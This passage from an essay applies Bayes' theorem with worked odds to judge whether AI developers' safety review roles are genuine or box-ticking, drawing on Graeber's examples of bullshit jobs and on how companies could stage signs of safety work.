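| What happened to the findings | 12 reviews changed no model, plan or launch, and the holder finished most of them after the launch | One test led an executive to delay a launch by nine days while engineers fixed the flaw |
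| Powers | Can comment on a launch | Can ask a named executive for a delay |
| The holder's testimony | Believes in the work, but doesn't know who reads it | Says executives have rejected her advice three times since the delay |
| What removal would change | Engineers would still run the tests, and the system card would be shorter | The model would have launched with the flaw |

The judge first gives each role a 30 per cent chance of being nominal. The judge then asks how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the role were nominal than if it were genuine.

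Role A's record of 12 reviews and no changes is what a nominal role would always produce. A genuine role could produce it too, because many models may deserve to launch as planned. Suppose a genuine reviewer would force a change one time in ten. The chance that she forces none in 12 reviews is

0.9^12 = 0.28

All 30 nominal roles would therefore have an empty record, and so would about 20 of the 70 genuine ones. Of those 50 roles, 30 are nominal, so the chance that Role A is nominal rises from 30 to about 60 per cent.

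The holder also finished most of her reviews after the launch. Suppose this is true of 80 per cent of the nominal roles with an empty record and 20 per cent of the genuine ones. That leaves 24 nominal roles and 4 genuine ones, so the chance that her role is nominal rises to 24 in 28, or about 86 per cent.

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds, which here means the chance that a role is nominal divided by the chance that it is genuine:

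new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if nominal ÷ chance of the evidence if genuine)

For Role A, the odds are (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (1 ÷ 0.28) × 4, or about 6.1 to 1, which is a chance of 86 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on how often a genuine reviewer would force a change. If she would do so only one time in twenty, the 12 reviews raise the chance to 44 per cent instead of 60. If she would do so one time in four, they raise it to 93 per cent. The judge should find out how often comparable reviewers force a change before giving much weight to a record without any. The starting figure also matters. Someone who started at 10 per cent would reach only 61 per cent after both pieces of evidence.

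At 86 per cent, Role A is probably nominal. It is probably box-ticking too, because the developer claims to review every model before release, but most of the reviews came afterwards. If the developer had claimed only to publish a review of every model, that claim would have been true.

Before choosing a remedy, the judge should look at the few reviews the holder finished in time. A reply from an executive would suggest that someone overruled her, and a note that she had two days for a two-week job would suggest that she lacked resources. If neither turns up, the developer should give her the test results earlier and hold each launch until her review has a written answer. If it won't do that, it should stop making the claim and give her other work.

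### Counting the same sign twice

Role A's two signs are related, because a late review can't change the launch it describes. The factor of four is therefore valid only if it compares roles whose reviews had already changed nothing. Genuine roles with an empty record probably have more late reviews than other genuine roles, since lateness is one reason for an empty record. If half of the 20 genuine roles with an empty record had late reviews, instead of a fifth, there would be 10 genuine roles with both signs and 24 nominal ones. The chance that Role A is nominal would then be about 71 per cent instead of 86.

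Suppose the judge now learns that Role A's holder doesn't attend launch meetings and hears the dates from public announcements. These facts add little to the verdict, because they are probably why her reviews were late, and the judge has already counted the lateness. The judge therefore shouldn't multiply by four again, which would bring the chance to 96 per cent. The facts do help with the remedy, since they show where to intervene.

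The 12 reviews may also overlap, though the calculation treats them as separate chances to force a change. If they covered minor updates to only three models, they might be closer to three chances. Since 0.9^3 is 0.73, the empty record would then raise the chance from 30 to just 37 per cent. A simple precaution is to group signs that share a cause and count each group once.

### Role B and its one delay

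By definition, a nominal role can't cause a delay, so if Role B had certainly caused one, the chance that it is nominal would be zero. But the launch may have slipped for another reason, and a manager may have wrongly credited the tester. Suppose that half of all genuine roles have a well-documented delay credited to them, and that 2 per cent of nominal ones do because of mistakes like these. Such a record is then 25 times more likely for a genuine role. If 70 out of 100 roles are genuine and 30 are nominal, 35 genuine roles and 0.6 nominal ones would have this record, so the chance that Role B is nominal falls from 30 to about 2 per cent.

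The same delay may appear in the tester's performance review, an executive's speech and the company's website, but the judge should count it only once.

Role B is almost certainly genuine, but the tester may have become an overruled specialist, because executives have rejected her advice three times since the delay. She would benefit from written reasons and a route of appeal, but a campaign against box-ticking wouldn't address her problem. The verdict applies only to the period the evidence covers, so somebody should reassess the role if the executive who approved the delay has left.

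### How a developer could stage the signs

A developer that knew what a judge would look for could provide it deliberately. It could set an internal launch date that it never meant to keep, then credit the safety team with the delay. It could also have executives sign forms saying they had read each report, or accept only recommendations that required no sacrifice, such as rewording the system card.

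Graeber saw props of this kind when he worked at a science library at the University of Chicago. His office mostly copied medical articles, and he learned that most of the copies went to lawyers who were suing doctors. The lawyers wanted an impressive pile of papers to show in court. Nobody expected anyone to read the pile, but the other side might pull out one article, so each had to look relevant. A file of safety decisions could pass a spot check in the same way.

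People lower in the organization can also do the staging. Alphonso, another of Graeber's correspondents, managed five translators whose head office gave them too little work. He adjusted his reports to make the translators look busy so that nobody would lose their job. A safety manager who feared cuts would have the same reason to exaggerate what the team had changed.

Staging weakens the evidence even when nobody can prove it. If staging raised the share of nominal roles with a documented delay from 2 to 20 per cent, such a record would be only 2.5 times as likely for a genuine role as for a nominal one. The chance that Role B is nominal would be about 15 per cent.

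Signs are harder to fake when they cost the company money or come from people outside the safety team. For example, a customer may remember being given an earlier launch date, and the engineers' version history may show what they changed between two tests. It also helps if the person judging chooses which finding to trace, since a company can prepare one good example more easily than a dozen.

Kokotajlo suggested a sign of this sort for the industry's promises to slow down. He told the senators that if the companies keep those promises, progress towards automating AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI will visibly slow, and outsiders will know that the promises weren't safetywashing. A slowdown would be harder to stage than an announcement, but outsiders would need the companies' data to see it, and progress can also slow because the research has become more difficult.

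### Roles that are partly nominal

Graeber's definition includes jobs that exist "primarily" to support a claim, so a role like Layla's due-diligence job can be mainly box-ticking without being nominal.

Judging a job by its title or written description can also miss useful work. Ophelia, who worked for an organisation that ran social marketing campaigns, told Graeber she had no idea what her title, "Portfolio Coordinator", meant. In practice she was the director's personal assistant, and on some days she seemed to be the only busy person in the office. Tania, a manager who couldn't dismiss an incompetent employee, said she wrote a sham job description so that she could hire someone to do his work.

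A mixed role is therefore better judged task by task. Suppose Role A's holder also spends one day a week writing rules for the system that blocks harmful requests, and engineers put those rules into use. The role as a whole is then not nominal, and the 86 per cent chance of having no effect applies only to her reviews, which take up the other four days. The developer should keep the rule-writing whatever it decides about the reviews.
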